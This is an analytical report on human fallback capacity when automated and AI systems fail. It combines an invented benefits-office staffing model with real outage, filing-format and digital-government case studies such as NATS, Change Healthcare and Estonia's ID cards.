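An example with invented numbers shows how these mechanisms combine. Suppose the benefits office is large and handles 1,000 cases a day, including new claims, appeals and changes of circumstances. Each case takes 30 minutes, so the office has 500 hours of work a day. If each caseworker spends six hours a day on cases, the office needs about 83 caseworkers.

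Some years later, claimants and the office both use AI. Claimants' agents send in 5,000 cases a day. Without AI, each case would take a caseworker 90 minutes, because they would have to decode the 300 fields and compare them with a long AI-written narrative. That would be 7,500 hours of work a day, enough for 1,250 caseworkers. The office has kept 20, who could clear 80 cases a day, or 1.6% of the total.

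The number of caseworkers needed has risen fifteenfold because there are five times as many cases and each takes three times as long. Only the extra time per case comes directly from the format. The table shows what would happen if the office could undo only one of these changes.

| | 30 minutes a case | 90 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases a day | 83 caseworkers needed; 20 can clear 24% | 250 needed; 20 can clear 8% |
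| 5,000 cases a day | 417 needed; 20 can clear 4.8% | 1,250 needed; 20 can clear 1.6% |

A format that people could read as easily as the old form would alone reduce the number of people needed by 833. Returning the caseload to its old level would alone reduce it by 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add up to the total, the caseload accounts for about 59% of the rise in people needed and the format for 41%. The staff cuts also matter, because 20 people could do only a quarter of the work even with the old form and caseload.

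In this example, the format accounts for a substantial share of the problem, but less than half. Readable records would triple the number of cases the 20 caseworkers could handle in an emergency. That might be enough to help the families closest to eviction, but more than 95% of cases would still go unhandled.

This division is rough. The format may have caused some of the extra volume, because agents are more likely to file when they can fill in the record for free. Volume might also fall if the claimants' agents stopped working at the same time as the office's. And some of the 90 minutes could come from wordy AI-written narratives, which a better schema wouldn't necessarily prevent. If people couldn't read the records at all, the format would be the whole problem, and hiring more staff wouldn't help.

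The format also affects how long recovery takes. Suppose each trained caseworker can train two newcomers a year. Starting from 20, the office would have 60 after one year, 180 after two, 540 after three and 1,620 after four. The office would need four years to reach the 1,250 caseworkers it needs with the new format, but three to reach the 417 it would need with a readable one.

### Do organisations really write for machines?

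Company reports offer some of the best evidence, because US companies file many of them and the SEC's server logs record the downloads. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies change their filings when more of the readers are machines. They estimated machine readership from automated downloads and from the share of each company owned by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, and cut back on language that algorithms score as negative.

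Companies might have changed their tone for other reasons, so Cao and colleagues looked at changes around two events. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in finance, which gave software a standard way to score a filing. In 2018 came BERT, a language model that can take account of context. Measured negativity fell around these events, which supports the view that companies were responding to machine readers. The link was stronger among companies that needed outside finance and those at less risk of lawsuits, which had more to gain or less to lose from managing their tone.

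This is good evidence that writers adapt to machines, but using fewer negative words doesn't make a report unreadable to people. *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability*, a study of XBRL, comes closer to showing harm to human readers. XBRL, which the SEC began to require in 2009, is a language for tagging the figures in company accounts so that software can extract them. After the first companies adopted it, the versions of their annual reports meant for people became harder to read relative to other companies' reports, and the effect lasted at least into the following year. It was concentrated among smaller adopters and those with complex finances or many figures to report.

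Managers probably paid less attention to the text while they were dealing with the tags; companies weren't simply disclosing more. A benefits office could neglect its human-readable records in the same way, without anyone deciding to. But the study covers the first adopters of an unfamiliar technology, so the effect may have faded as companies got used to it.

AI gives companies another reason to write for machines. USTP's *Study*, led by an Austrian university, analysed more than 2,500 prompts and answers about 20 listed companies in late 2025. ChatGPT drew on the companies' own material in 85% of cases, so a company can influence the answers investors get by changing its own reports.

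Some companies already seem to draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a more favourable reading from AI models by moving paragraphs without rewriting them. Other students then try to undo the bias. The reordering can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. A report ordered to suit a model may be harder for a person to follow, but the article doesn't cover how many companies do this or how readers cope.

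Easier language doesn't guarantee that people learn more, either. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US company reports. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT launched. AI can make these sections shorter and simpler, but investors seemed to learn less the more companies used it to draft them.

### One filing for people and machines

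Companies at first filed their XBRL data separately from the report that people read. In 2018 the SEC began to phase in inline XBRL, which combines the two in one document. An annual report might show revenue of 4,210 in a table, with invisible tags that identify the number as revenue, in millions of dollars, for a particular company and year. Software reads the tags, while a person sees an ordinary table in a web browser and can click on the number for more detail.

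*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) reports that fewer than 3% of regular filings used inline XBRL in 2018, but almost all quarterly reports did after 2022. A format readable by both people and machines can therefore spread within a few years, at least when a regulator requires it.

A record that people can see may still be hard for them to read. Du and Tang examined 207,684 filings and found that in 2024 longer reports tended to be more accessible to machines, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The largest companies' reports were the most burdensome for people, even though they were also the best supplied with structured data. A regulator that tracked only machine access could see it improve for years without noticing that people were struggling with the reports.

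Du and Tang also tested which formats AI models need. Six models answered 432 numerical questions about filings, and the researchers presented the information in 12 different ways. An answer counted as correct only if it also cited the right evidence. Some of the results were:

| What the models received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passages that a keyword search found in the ordinary report | 47.2% |
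| The same kind of report, with better handling of tables | 58.8% |
| The full XBRL data | 94.2% |
| Exactly the relevant facts, as plain text | 99.5% |
| Exactly the relevant facts, in XBRL | 99.6% |

The models had trouble finding the right figures and reconstructing tables, but once they had the relevant facts, they did nearly as well with plain text as with tagged data. This weakens the technical case for records that only machines can read. The benefits office could presumably keep a form people can read, add tags or a good index, and lose little accuracy. However, the experiment covered only standard numerical questions, and a benefits claim also includes circumstances that are hard to put into numbers.

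AI might make special machine formats unnecessary. In Thomson Reuters' *As AI advances, XBRL faces fresh questions over cost and value*, Joe Holmes, chief accounting officer at Thermo Fisher Scientific, predicts that XBRL will eventually become outdated and not worth its cost. Yin Luo of Wolfe Research replies that tagged data is far more accurate than asking AI to interpret large amounts of text. Du and Tang's results support Luo's view for now, at least where software must find the figures itself. But if Holmes is right, AI will adapt to documents written for people, and organisations will have less reason to fit their formats to AI.

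A form like this would mainly solve the benefits office's problem of unreadable records. It would do nothing about the volume of 5,000 cases a day, and little for a claimant who wants to speak to someone.

### A live case: prior authorisation

In the United States, doctors often need a health insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before a scan or an operation, or the insurer won't pay. The federal government is moving this process onto standard APIs while insurers and clinics are both starting to use AI, so it is a fairly close real-world counterpart to the benefits office.

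The rule comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees the main public health insurance programmes. It applies to insurers and state agencies that provide coverage under those programmes, and to insurers on the federal insurance marketplace. As CMS (2024) explained, they generally have until 1 January 2027 to offer an API for prior authorisation. It works roughly like this:

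1. The clinic's software checks whether the insurer covers the treatment and which documents it wants.
2. The software sends the request.
3. The insurer's system approves the request and says when the approval ends, refuses it and gives a specific reason, or asks for more information.

The API must use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. None of this requires AI, since ordinary software can copy the information from a patient's record.

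That deadline was still in force in mid-November 2026, but few insurers were ready. Most were struggling to connect their IT systems and adapt their procedures (Heath, 2026, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*). Federal agencies were offering insurers and clinics a virtual environment for testing their systems (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization*). Insurers have also voluntarily committed to standardising electronic requests for most medical services. They will adopt the standards on a rolling basis from the same date (Thornton, 2026, *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*).

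So far the rule still lets insurers send their decisions by routes that people can use, including portal, fax, email, post and telephone. Since January 2026 most insurers have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days, which leaves time for a person to read the file. In an American Medical Association survey covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*, phone calls were still the most common way for doctors to request approval for medical services.

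Clinics are also under little pressure to use the API. Medicare will ask doctors and hospitals to report whether they used it, and a doctor will need to make only one request through it during 2027. CMS had proposed measuring the share of requests that went through the API, but settled for a yes-or-no answer. A doctor can therefore make one request electronically and the rest by phone. Doctors could lose that option if calls became so rare that insurers no longer wanted to pay people to answer them.

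The rule doesn't yet cover drugs. In April 2026 CMS proposed adding them, and if it adopts the proposal, most of the changes would apply from October 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to Expand Interoperability Requirements to Drug Pre-Authorization (FAQ)*.

Both clinics and insurers now use AI for prior authorization. ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* reports that clinics increasingly use it to submit documents and respond to refusals, which leads to automated exchanges with insurers. One doctor it quotes, Dr Troublefield, believes that AI has made refusals faster and that insurers have their systems "set high for denials". But insurers including Blue Shield of California promise almost instant decisions and less work for doctors, according to North Carolina Medical Society's *Physicians say prior authorization stands in the way of medically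 necessary care*.

There is much less evidence on how widely insurers use AI or how it affects refusals. *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (Lubell, 2025) describes an AMA survey in which 61% of doctors feared that insurers' AI was increasing refusals. The figure was 60% in the survey that Fierce Healthcare covered. These surveys measure doctors' worries, which may be justified, but doctors can't see how an insurer reached its decision. The AMA has also cited a Senate report as finding that AI refused claims up to 16 times as often as human reviewers did. "Up to" suggests an extreme case, and the comparison could mislead if AI and people reviewed different kinds of claims.

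Automated appeals could overwhelm human reviewers whatever format they arrive in. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests a day and clinics appeal against one in ten. If each appeal takes an hour to review and reviewers work six hours a day, the insurer needs 17 reviewers. If AI lets clinics appeal against every refusal, the insurer needs 167. The new APIs might make such appeals easier to send, but software can also send them by fax.

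## How well do people take over when the system stops?

The staffing figures for the benefits office and the insurer are invented, but several large failures since 2023 offer real evidence. All involved ordinary software and networks, not AI. They show how much work people can do when a system they rely on stops, and whether they are limited by staffing, training, or a format that nobody will accept from a person.

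### Sixty flight plans an hour

The best figures come from British air traffic control. Before a plane flies through controlled airspace, its airline files a flight plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. Software at NATS, the company that manages UK air traffic, picks out the British part of each route and passes it to the controllers. That software stopped on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday.

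The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the flight plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the point where the plane would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the plane seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and shut down to keep it from reaching controllers. A backup running identical software then received the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

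Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The Swanwick control centre had seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. If all seven were in constant use, each plan took about seven minutes. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full plan.

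Much of that effort couldn't go to new flights because staff first updated the ones already in the air. Planes change speed, height and route after take-off, and controllers need correct data about them. Airlines also tend to change their plans more often during disruption, which gives staff more data to type in. The limit on flights entering UK airspace started at 360 an hour at 11:00 and fell to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, although it didn't cover long-haul flights from outside the region.

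NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the manual fallback kept people safe, as NATS had designed it to, though it was never meant to handle a normal day's flights.

The main limit here was the shortage of trained staff and terminals rather than the data format, since trained staff could read and enter the plans. NATS estimated that doing 80% of the software's work by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the seven busiest months, cost £10.75 million a year, and lead to more errors. The review panel agreed that the extra staffing wasn't justified.

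Human delays also slowed NATS's repair of the software. The engineer who could fully restart it was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff waited more than four hours before contacting the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

US controllers had an even more limited fallback on 13 November 2026. A router that technicians had installed on a faulty fibre line in Arkansas flooded the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network with messages. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The FAA halted departures nationwide. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that flights resumed nearly five hours after the trouble began and that airlines cancelled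 about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault.

Planes already in the air landed safely using established procedures, as Bohrer and D’Innocenzio reported in *Inside the FAA’s Communication Breakdown*. Because departures were halted, there is no manual rate to compare with the British one. In both countries, the fallback mainly helped people finish the most dangerous work safely and postpone the rest.

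### Medical claims that insurers wouldn't take on paper

Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse, passes claims and payments between American clinics and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year. After a ransomware attack on 21 February 2024, the company took dozens of its claims systems offline. Two months later, many hospitals were still not back to full operations, according to *Hospitals still affected by Change hack, AHA says* in Becker's Hospital Review.

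There is no good figure for how many claims clinics managed to send by hand. The closest comes from Kodiak Solutions, a data company whose clients include 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 doctors. The value of the claims these clients submitted fell by $6.3 billion in the first three weeks, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* (2025). We can't turn this into a percentage without knowing the value of the claims they normally submit.

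The association also surveyed about 1,000 hospitals in March 2024. In its summary, *Change Healthcare cyberattack having significant disruptions on patient care, hospitals’ finances* (2024), 94% of them reported financial damage and 74% an effect on patient care. Most used workarounds, which they generally found very labour-intensive. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *AHA* (2024) adds that 81% of hospitals called the workarounds only somewhat successful and 11% unsuccessful, so at most 8% were satisfied. These figures may overstate the damage, because the association was pressing Congress for help at the time and hospitals in trouble may have been more likely to answer.

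Doctors' comments help explain why paper didn't work. In the American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare survey results* (2024), one doctor complained that they couldn't send paper claims to insurers that require electronic billing. In its *Change Healthcare follow up survey results*, another wrote that most insurers kept their usual rules for paper, took four weeks to process a claim, and then refused it if it contained any error.

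Switching to another clearinghouse was also hard. In the follow-up survey, 36% of doctors cited exclusive contracts or insurers' incompatible systems as obstacles, and one practice had 9,000 claims refused after it switched. In the other survey, two-thirds of hospitals found switching difficult or very difficult.

This is a real case of an office whose partners accept only machine submissions. We can't tell from a few comments how many insurers behaved this way, and the shortage of labour clearly mattered too. But the formats and rules that insurers insisted on were a much bigger obstacle here than in air traffic control, and hiring more typists wouldn't have removed it. Insurers could have removed much of it in a day by accepting paper on easier terms, though they would then have needed people to read the paper submissions.

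### Ninety-five days in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, workers moving lithium batteries started a fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. All 709 government systems there stopped. Engineers restored 693 of them by 14 November and the last 16 on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

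State auditors found that the centre had never set target recovery times, so its staff began with the most damaged rooms rather than the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore, Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports. A study for the auditors estimated the total damage at about 351 billion won.

After the fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service, staff took over some services easily. When the online form for foreign visitors stopped accepting addresses in South Korea, border officers typed them in until the service returned three days after the fire, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The ministry also sent people who needed immigration certificates to its local offices and waived the fee (*국가정보자원관리원 화재 관련 출입국 사실증명 발급 안내*, 2025). In other cases people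 had to wait. The Korea Times (2025) quotes someone who postponed a contract for moving house because the online portal couldn't provide a copy of their residence record.

When the national disease control agency lost its infectious disease reporting system for about a month, it took reports of the most dangerous diseases by telephone. For less urgent ones, it had online forms running on a commercial service within a day, and these asked local health centres only for the essential details. The forms recorded 3,913 cases of the diseases that the agency later checked, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored system for the same period. The difference seems to be partly because laboratories confirmed some cases later.

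A shorter record that people could fill in kept most of the useful information, which suggests that a benefits office could also manage for a while with far fewer than 300 fields. But the health centres did not go back to paper. The agency thought telephone and fax couldn't handle so many cases, so it moved the work to different software.

South Korea was limited mainly by a lack of working backups, and less by staffing or formats. The committee's plan therefore provides some form of backup for 134 systems in 2026, at a cost of 306 billion won, and requires yearly recovery drills at institutions that have backup systems. The plan takes into account whether a service has an alternative when ranking its importance, but it addresses computer failures mostly by adding more computers.

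### Do people lose the skill?

In most of these failures, the staff still knew how to do the work. Staff at Swanwick regularly corrected flight plans by hand, and clinics had people who understood billing. Staff might lose that knowledge after years of relying on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

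The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI has usually raised detection rates in randomised trials, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas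 to find, or that working conditions had got worse.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them. If so, they might recover within weeks of working without AI, but the study didn't test this. The study is weak evidence that the loss would be permanent, but it is a good reason to run a longer trial with a comparison group.

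Even if AI caused the whole fall, these doctors still found adenomas at about four-fifths of their earlier rate, while NATS kept about 8% of its usual speed. The first figure measures quality and the second quantity, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that in the first few years after an organisation adopts AI, a shortage of staff will matter more than a lack of practice.

Retirement is probably a bigger threat to skill than lack of practice, because people who retire take all their knowledge with them. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, the expertise needed to maintain NATS's old flight-data systems will effectively be gone by 2030, as the people who have it retire. NATS had planned to replace those systems by 2015 but now expects to do so in 2030. Any further delay would leave it dependent on software that hardly anyone could repair.

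### What carries over to AI

The calculations for these outages should apply to AI with little change, because a person needs minutes for work that software does almost instantly, whether the software is a language model or an old flight-plan processor. Partners' rules should carry over in the same way, since an insurer that refuses paper will refuse it whatever has failed at the clinic.

Taking over from AI could be harder than typing in a flight plan, which takes practice but fairly little judgement. An AI system in a benefits office may be weighing evidence about a family's circumstances, and a caseworker who takes over has to think the case through again.

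Staff also need to know when to take over. NATS's software detected a contradiction and stopped, so engineers knew at once that something was wrong. A language model that misreads a claim may still produce a plausible decision. Staff might not notice the error for weeks, and would then have to redo old decisions as well as handle new ones.

In another respect, AI may be easier to replace than these systems were, because a rival's model will often be available, as it was when the Pentagon dropped Claude. NATS had no second company's flight-plan processor ready to take over, and its own backup failed because it ran the same software. Organisations may therefore lose all access to AI less often than they lose a specialised system, although two agents built on one model could fail together as NATS's systems did.

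### Hours, months or for good

How long the system stays down matters as much as how fast people can work. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the benefits office receives 5,000 cases a day and its 20 caseworkers can together clear 80 a day by hand. If the AI stops for one day, 4,920 cases are left. If it can process an extra 1,000 a day after it restarts, it will clear the backlog in five days. For most claimants that delay is a nuisance, and the office could reasonably do no more than pick out the most urgent cases.

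Some work can't wait even that long. A flight plan is useless if it is processed after the plane was due to land. American clinics could submit their claims late, but they still had to pay their staff on time.

If the office gives up AI for good, it has options that it doesn't have during an afternoon's outage. It can hire and train people, shorten the 300-field record, and ask the ministry to make banks accept paper. The 8% at NATS is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with several years' notice. However, outages can also make manual work look easier to sustain than it is. Staff can work late and postpone everything that isn't urgent for a few days, but not for years. A permanent return also needs experienced people to teach the newcomers, and those people may have left.

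The hardest case may be a stop that lasts for months, as in South Korea and at Change Healthcare, because the work can't be put off that long and there is too little time to train enough people. A legal dispute with an AI supplier could easily last that long. If the benefits office lost its AI for 95 days, about 467,000 cases would pile up, and clearing them afterwards would take more than 15 months. Its 20 caseworkers could each train two newcomers a year, so by the end of the outage they would have about ten new colleagues, who together could clear another 40 cases a day.

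## What do digital government cases show about keeping a way out?

When a system stops, what people can do depends largely on choices made years earlier, such as whether records stay readable and who may act without the computer. Four government cases show the effects of such choices: Estonia's data exchange and identity cards, Denmark's rules for writing laws, India's identity checks for food rations, and the office documents of Massachusetts and Schleswig-Holstein. None of these systems was built around AI, but they can be compared on who controls the standard, whether one part can be replaced without replacing the rest, and whether a citizen or official can act without the system.

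### Estonia's separate databases and single card

Estonian public bodies keep their own databases and query one another's through X-Road, a data exchange system in use since 2001. For example, the office that pays family benefits could use it to check a child's address in the population register.

1. The office's software passes the query to the office's own security server, a gateway that every member of X-Road must have.
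2. The gateway signs the query with the office's digital key and sends it over an encrypted connection to the register's gateway.
3. The register's gateway checks the signature and whether this office may use this service, then passes the query to the database.
4. The answer comes back the same way. Both gateways log the messages and regularly time-stamp the logs, so neither side can later deny what it sent.

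X-Road's central server keeps the list of members, but data go directly between members and no third party has access to them, according to the system's security documentation. Interoperable Europe's *X-Road* lists the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, a body set up by the governments that use the system, as the owner. The software is free and open-source.

This design makes suppliers easier to replace. The register can buy a new database from another company, and the benefits office won't notice as long as the new one answers the same queries. X-Road itself is much harder to replace, because every member relies on it and on a few shared services, such as time-stamping. If the time-stamping service fails, a gateway keeps processing messages for only four hours by default, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. Estonian law also forbids public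 bodies to set up separate databases for the same data, so an office may have no copy of its own to fall back on.

The most serious test came from the identity card, which Estonians use to log in to public services and sign documents. Each card's chip holds a private key, a secret number used to prove who the holder is. Anyone may see the matching public key, but it should be practically impossible to work out the private key from it. On 30 August 2017 researchers warned the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) that a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon could let an attacker do this and impersonate the holder. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

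Estonia fixed the cards with a software update instead of replacing them. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) describes the update, which was developed with Estonian companies and could be installed from home. It switched the card to a different type of cryptography that the chip already supported. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards that still had the flaw, so these cards couldn't be used online until their holders updated them. By 8 December holders had updated about 330,000. Some went to police stations and other government offices, which GovInsider's *Estonia’s digital ID shutdown brings security to the spotlight* described as packed.

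Nobody is known to have misused the flaw, and the suspended cards remained valid as identity and travel documents (RIA, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*). Holders could still show their cards to a clerk, and people with Mobile-ID, which keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card, could still use online services.

Estonia's response was impressive, but for nine weeks it kept accepting cards that it knew might be insecure. Services such as prescriptions and bank transfers relied on the cards, so switching them off at once would have done certain harm to prevent a theoretical attack. An analysis quoted by Schneier (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, recommended relying less on one identity platform, promoting several alternatives, and designing future platforms so that their algorithms can be changed. Estonia was able to repair the cards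 quickly partly because the chip happened to support a second algorithm.

### Danish laws that software can apply

In Denmark, the pressure to suit machines has reached the law itself. All the parties in parliament agreed in January 2018 that new legislation should be "digital by default" from 1 July that year. The Agency for Digitisation's *Political agreement regarding digital-ready legislation* asks officials to write rules that are "simple, clear and capable of digital administration". Its seven principles are roughly these:

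- rules should be simple and clear
- communication with citizens should be digital
- software should be able to process cases automatically
- authorities should share concepts and reuse data
- data should be handled securely
- new systems should use existing public infrastructure
- the rules should help prevent fraud and error

A clear rule helps clerks as well as software, even if this looks like the kind of law that Kulveit and colleagues fear, written for machines at the expense of people. Simplifying a law becomes a problem when it removes judgement. Suppose a law covers "reasonable" housing costs and a new version covers costs of up to 900 a month. Software can apply the new version, as can a clerk working by hand, but neither can make an exception for a family that pays 920 because a disabled child needs a ground-floor flat. The clerk could take over if the software failed, but would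 have less judgement to contribute than before.

Denmark had good reason to want simpler rules. In 2013, its tax authority launched EFI, a system for automatically collecting debts owed to public bodies. The authority had to stop the automatic collection in 2015, after lawyers found that EFI was collecting some debts unlawfully, including debts that were too old to collect. *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*, Olsen's presentation on the Danish policy, describes the underlying difficulties in debt collection. Interest rates, time limits, fees and rights of appeal varied by type of debt, and the data on individual debts were incomplete and inconsistent.

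Those problems also made it hard for people to take over. Officials could collect some debts by hand, but they had to use the same unreliable records to work out which rules applied to each one, and unpaid debts piled up. Denmark eventually moved the work to another computer system. EFI therefore supports the case for digital-ready law better than the case against it, because rules too complicated for software may also be too complicated for a large staff working quickly.

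It is less clear how much the policy has achieved. Ministries must describe how a bill will affect citizens, data and IT systems, and by November 2020 they had sent more than 270 proposals for review, according to the Agency for Digitisation's *International Recognition of Denmark's Work on Digital-Ready Legislation*. That count does not measure whether the resulting laws were easier to apply. The agency's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* also says that laws must follow the principles "as far as possible", which leaves ministries some discretion.

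Denmark protects the human route more directly in its rules on post. Since November 2014, residents aged 15 and over have had to receive letters from public bodies through a digital mailbox unless they get an exemption. They can qualify if, for example, a disability prevents them from using the mailbox, they have no computer within reach, or they struggle with the language. Public bodies must then write to them on paper.

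By 2018, 91% of people in this age group were registered for the digital mailbox, according to the Danish government's *World-class digital service* (2018). The remaining 9% were more than 400,000 people, enough to keep a paper service in regular use. A manager could much more easily forget an exemption that only 500 people used.

But a legal right to paper post works only if someone delivers it. PostNord, the national postal company, stopped delivering letters in Denmark at the end of 2025 because people were sending so few. The exempt residents still get paper post only because a private company, DAO, now delivers letters instead.

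### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

India has the best evidence on what happens to people when an identity check fails. Residents have a 12-digit number, Aadhaar, linked to their fingerprints and iris scans in a database that a national agency controls. Jharkhand, a poor state in the east, uses Aadhaar to check who collects subsidised grain.

Families buy this grain from local ration dealers. Dealers used to record sales by hand, so a dishonest one could write down a sale that never happened and sell the grain elsewhere. The Wire reported that the state moved towards a "paperless" system between August and October 2016. In most shops, a household member now had to put a finger on a reader, which checked the print against the Aadhaar database.

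*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change with an experiment. The state introduced the check at different times in 132 subdistricts, home to about 15 million beneficiaries. The researchers chose at random which subdistricts would go first, so they could compare places that had the check with similar places that didn't yet have it.

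The fingerprint check by itself did not measurably reduce corruption. The average household received about as much grain as before but had slightly more trouble getting it. The 23% of households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less grain.

In mid-2017 the state began using the sales records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If a dealer had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 80, the state assumed 20 were still in the shop and sent 20 fewer. This cut theft substantially. But some dealers no longer had that leftover grain, and some passed the shortage on to their customers. Households bore between about a fifth and a third of the total reduction, so for every rupee they lost, the state prevented roughly two to four rupees of theft.

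At some point during the period, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations. Whether the savings justified this depends on how much worse it is for a poor family to lose a rupee's worth of food than for the state to lose a rupee to theft. If it is four times as bad, the savings did not justify the harm.

The economist Jean Drèze and others had already called the policy "pain without gain". In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and co-authors objected that Muralidharan and colleagues' summary of their findings was misleading, because the state soon gave up the stricter deliveries. Muralidharan and colleagues defended the summary. Both sides agree that the fingerprint check alone brought costs without much benefit, and they disagree mainly about how much a short-lived saving should count. The policy's later improvement did little for households that had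 already missed their rations.

The state had some fallbacks in case the system failed. Shops with poor internet connections could work offline, and elsewhere a customer whose fingerprint didn't match could, in principle, use a password sent to a registered phone. In October 2017 the national government told states not to refuse rations to eligible people who had no Aadhaar number or whose fingerprint check had failed. In those cases, dealers were to check the ration card and record the sale in a separate exceptions register.

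These rules left dealers a lot of discretion. Where deliveries were stricter, a dealer who handed over grain without a recorded fingerprint could receive less the next month unless the state also counted the exceptions, so refusing the customer was safer. An override that is easy to use also helps dishonest dealers steal grain, because they can invent exceptions as readily as ordinary sales. A state can manage this risk by auditing a sample of exceptions, but the audits need staff.

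A similar reform in Andhra Pradesh turned out better. The same three economists ran a randomised study there of biometric cards used to pay pensions and public works wages. Theft fell, payments arrived sooner, and there was no sign that people lost access. One likely reason is that officials could still pay people who had no card. The reforms also differed in other ways, including who made the payments, so the comparison doesn't prove that this override was decisive. But in their later review of both reforms, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar listed safeguards first among their five recommendations.

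### Massachusetts and OpenDocument

Office documents pose a milder problem because people can usually do the same work in another program. Even so, two governments have found it hard to stop using Microsoft Office.

In September 2005 the Massachusetts technology office told state agencies to save their documents in OpenDocument starting in January 2007. OpenDocument is an open standard for text files, spreadsheets and presentations. The office wanted public records to stay readable without any particular company's software. At the time, Microsoft Office couldn't save files in the format.

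Microsoft objected to the change, and some legislators questioned whether the office had the authority to impose it. Disability groups objected because blind employees used screen readers, programs that read documents aloud, and these worked much better with Microsoft Office than with the alternatives. Moving to a format open to every supplier would have kept some state employees from doing their work.

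The office responded with a converter that let staff keep Microsoft Office and save their files as OpenDocument. This solved much of the accessibility problem but removed most of the pressure to change programs. In August 2007 the state added Microsoft's new format, Office Open XML, to its list of approved standards, so agencies no longer had to use OpenDocument. Massachusetts had a fixed date for the switch, as the Southern railways did, but the office that set it lacked the political support to enforce it.

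### Schleswig-Holstein's move from Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has gone much further. It had looked at its options before. A paper in the state parliament's archive shows that Microsoft had given officials until 15 March 2007 to decide whether to join a new contract. After that, the offer would expire and the state would lose its right to updates for 9,105 licences.

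The state's parliament decided in favour of open-source software in 2020. Schrödter (2024), the minister in charge, planned to move 30,000 workplaces to LibreOffice, a free office program, and timed the move for around the end of Microsoft's support for Office 2016 in autumn 2025. OpenDocument is now the state's standard file format.

Heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched by the end of 2025. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the costs in about seven months.

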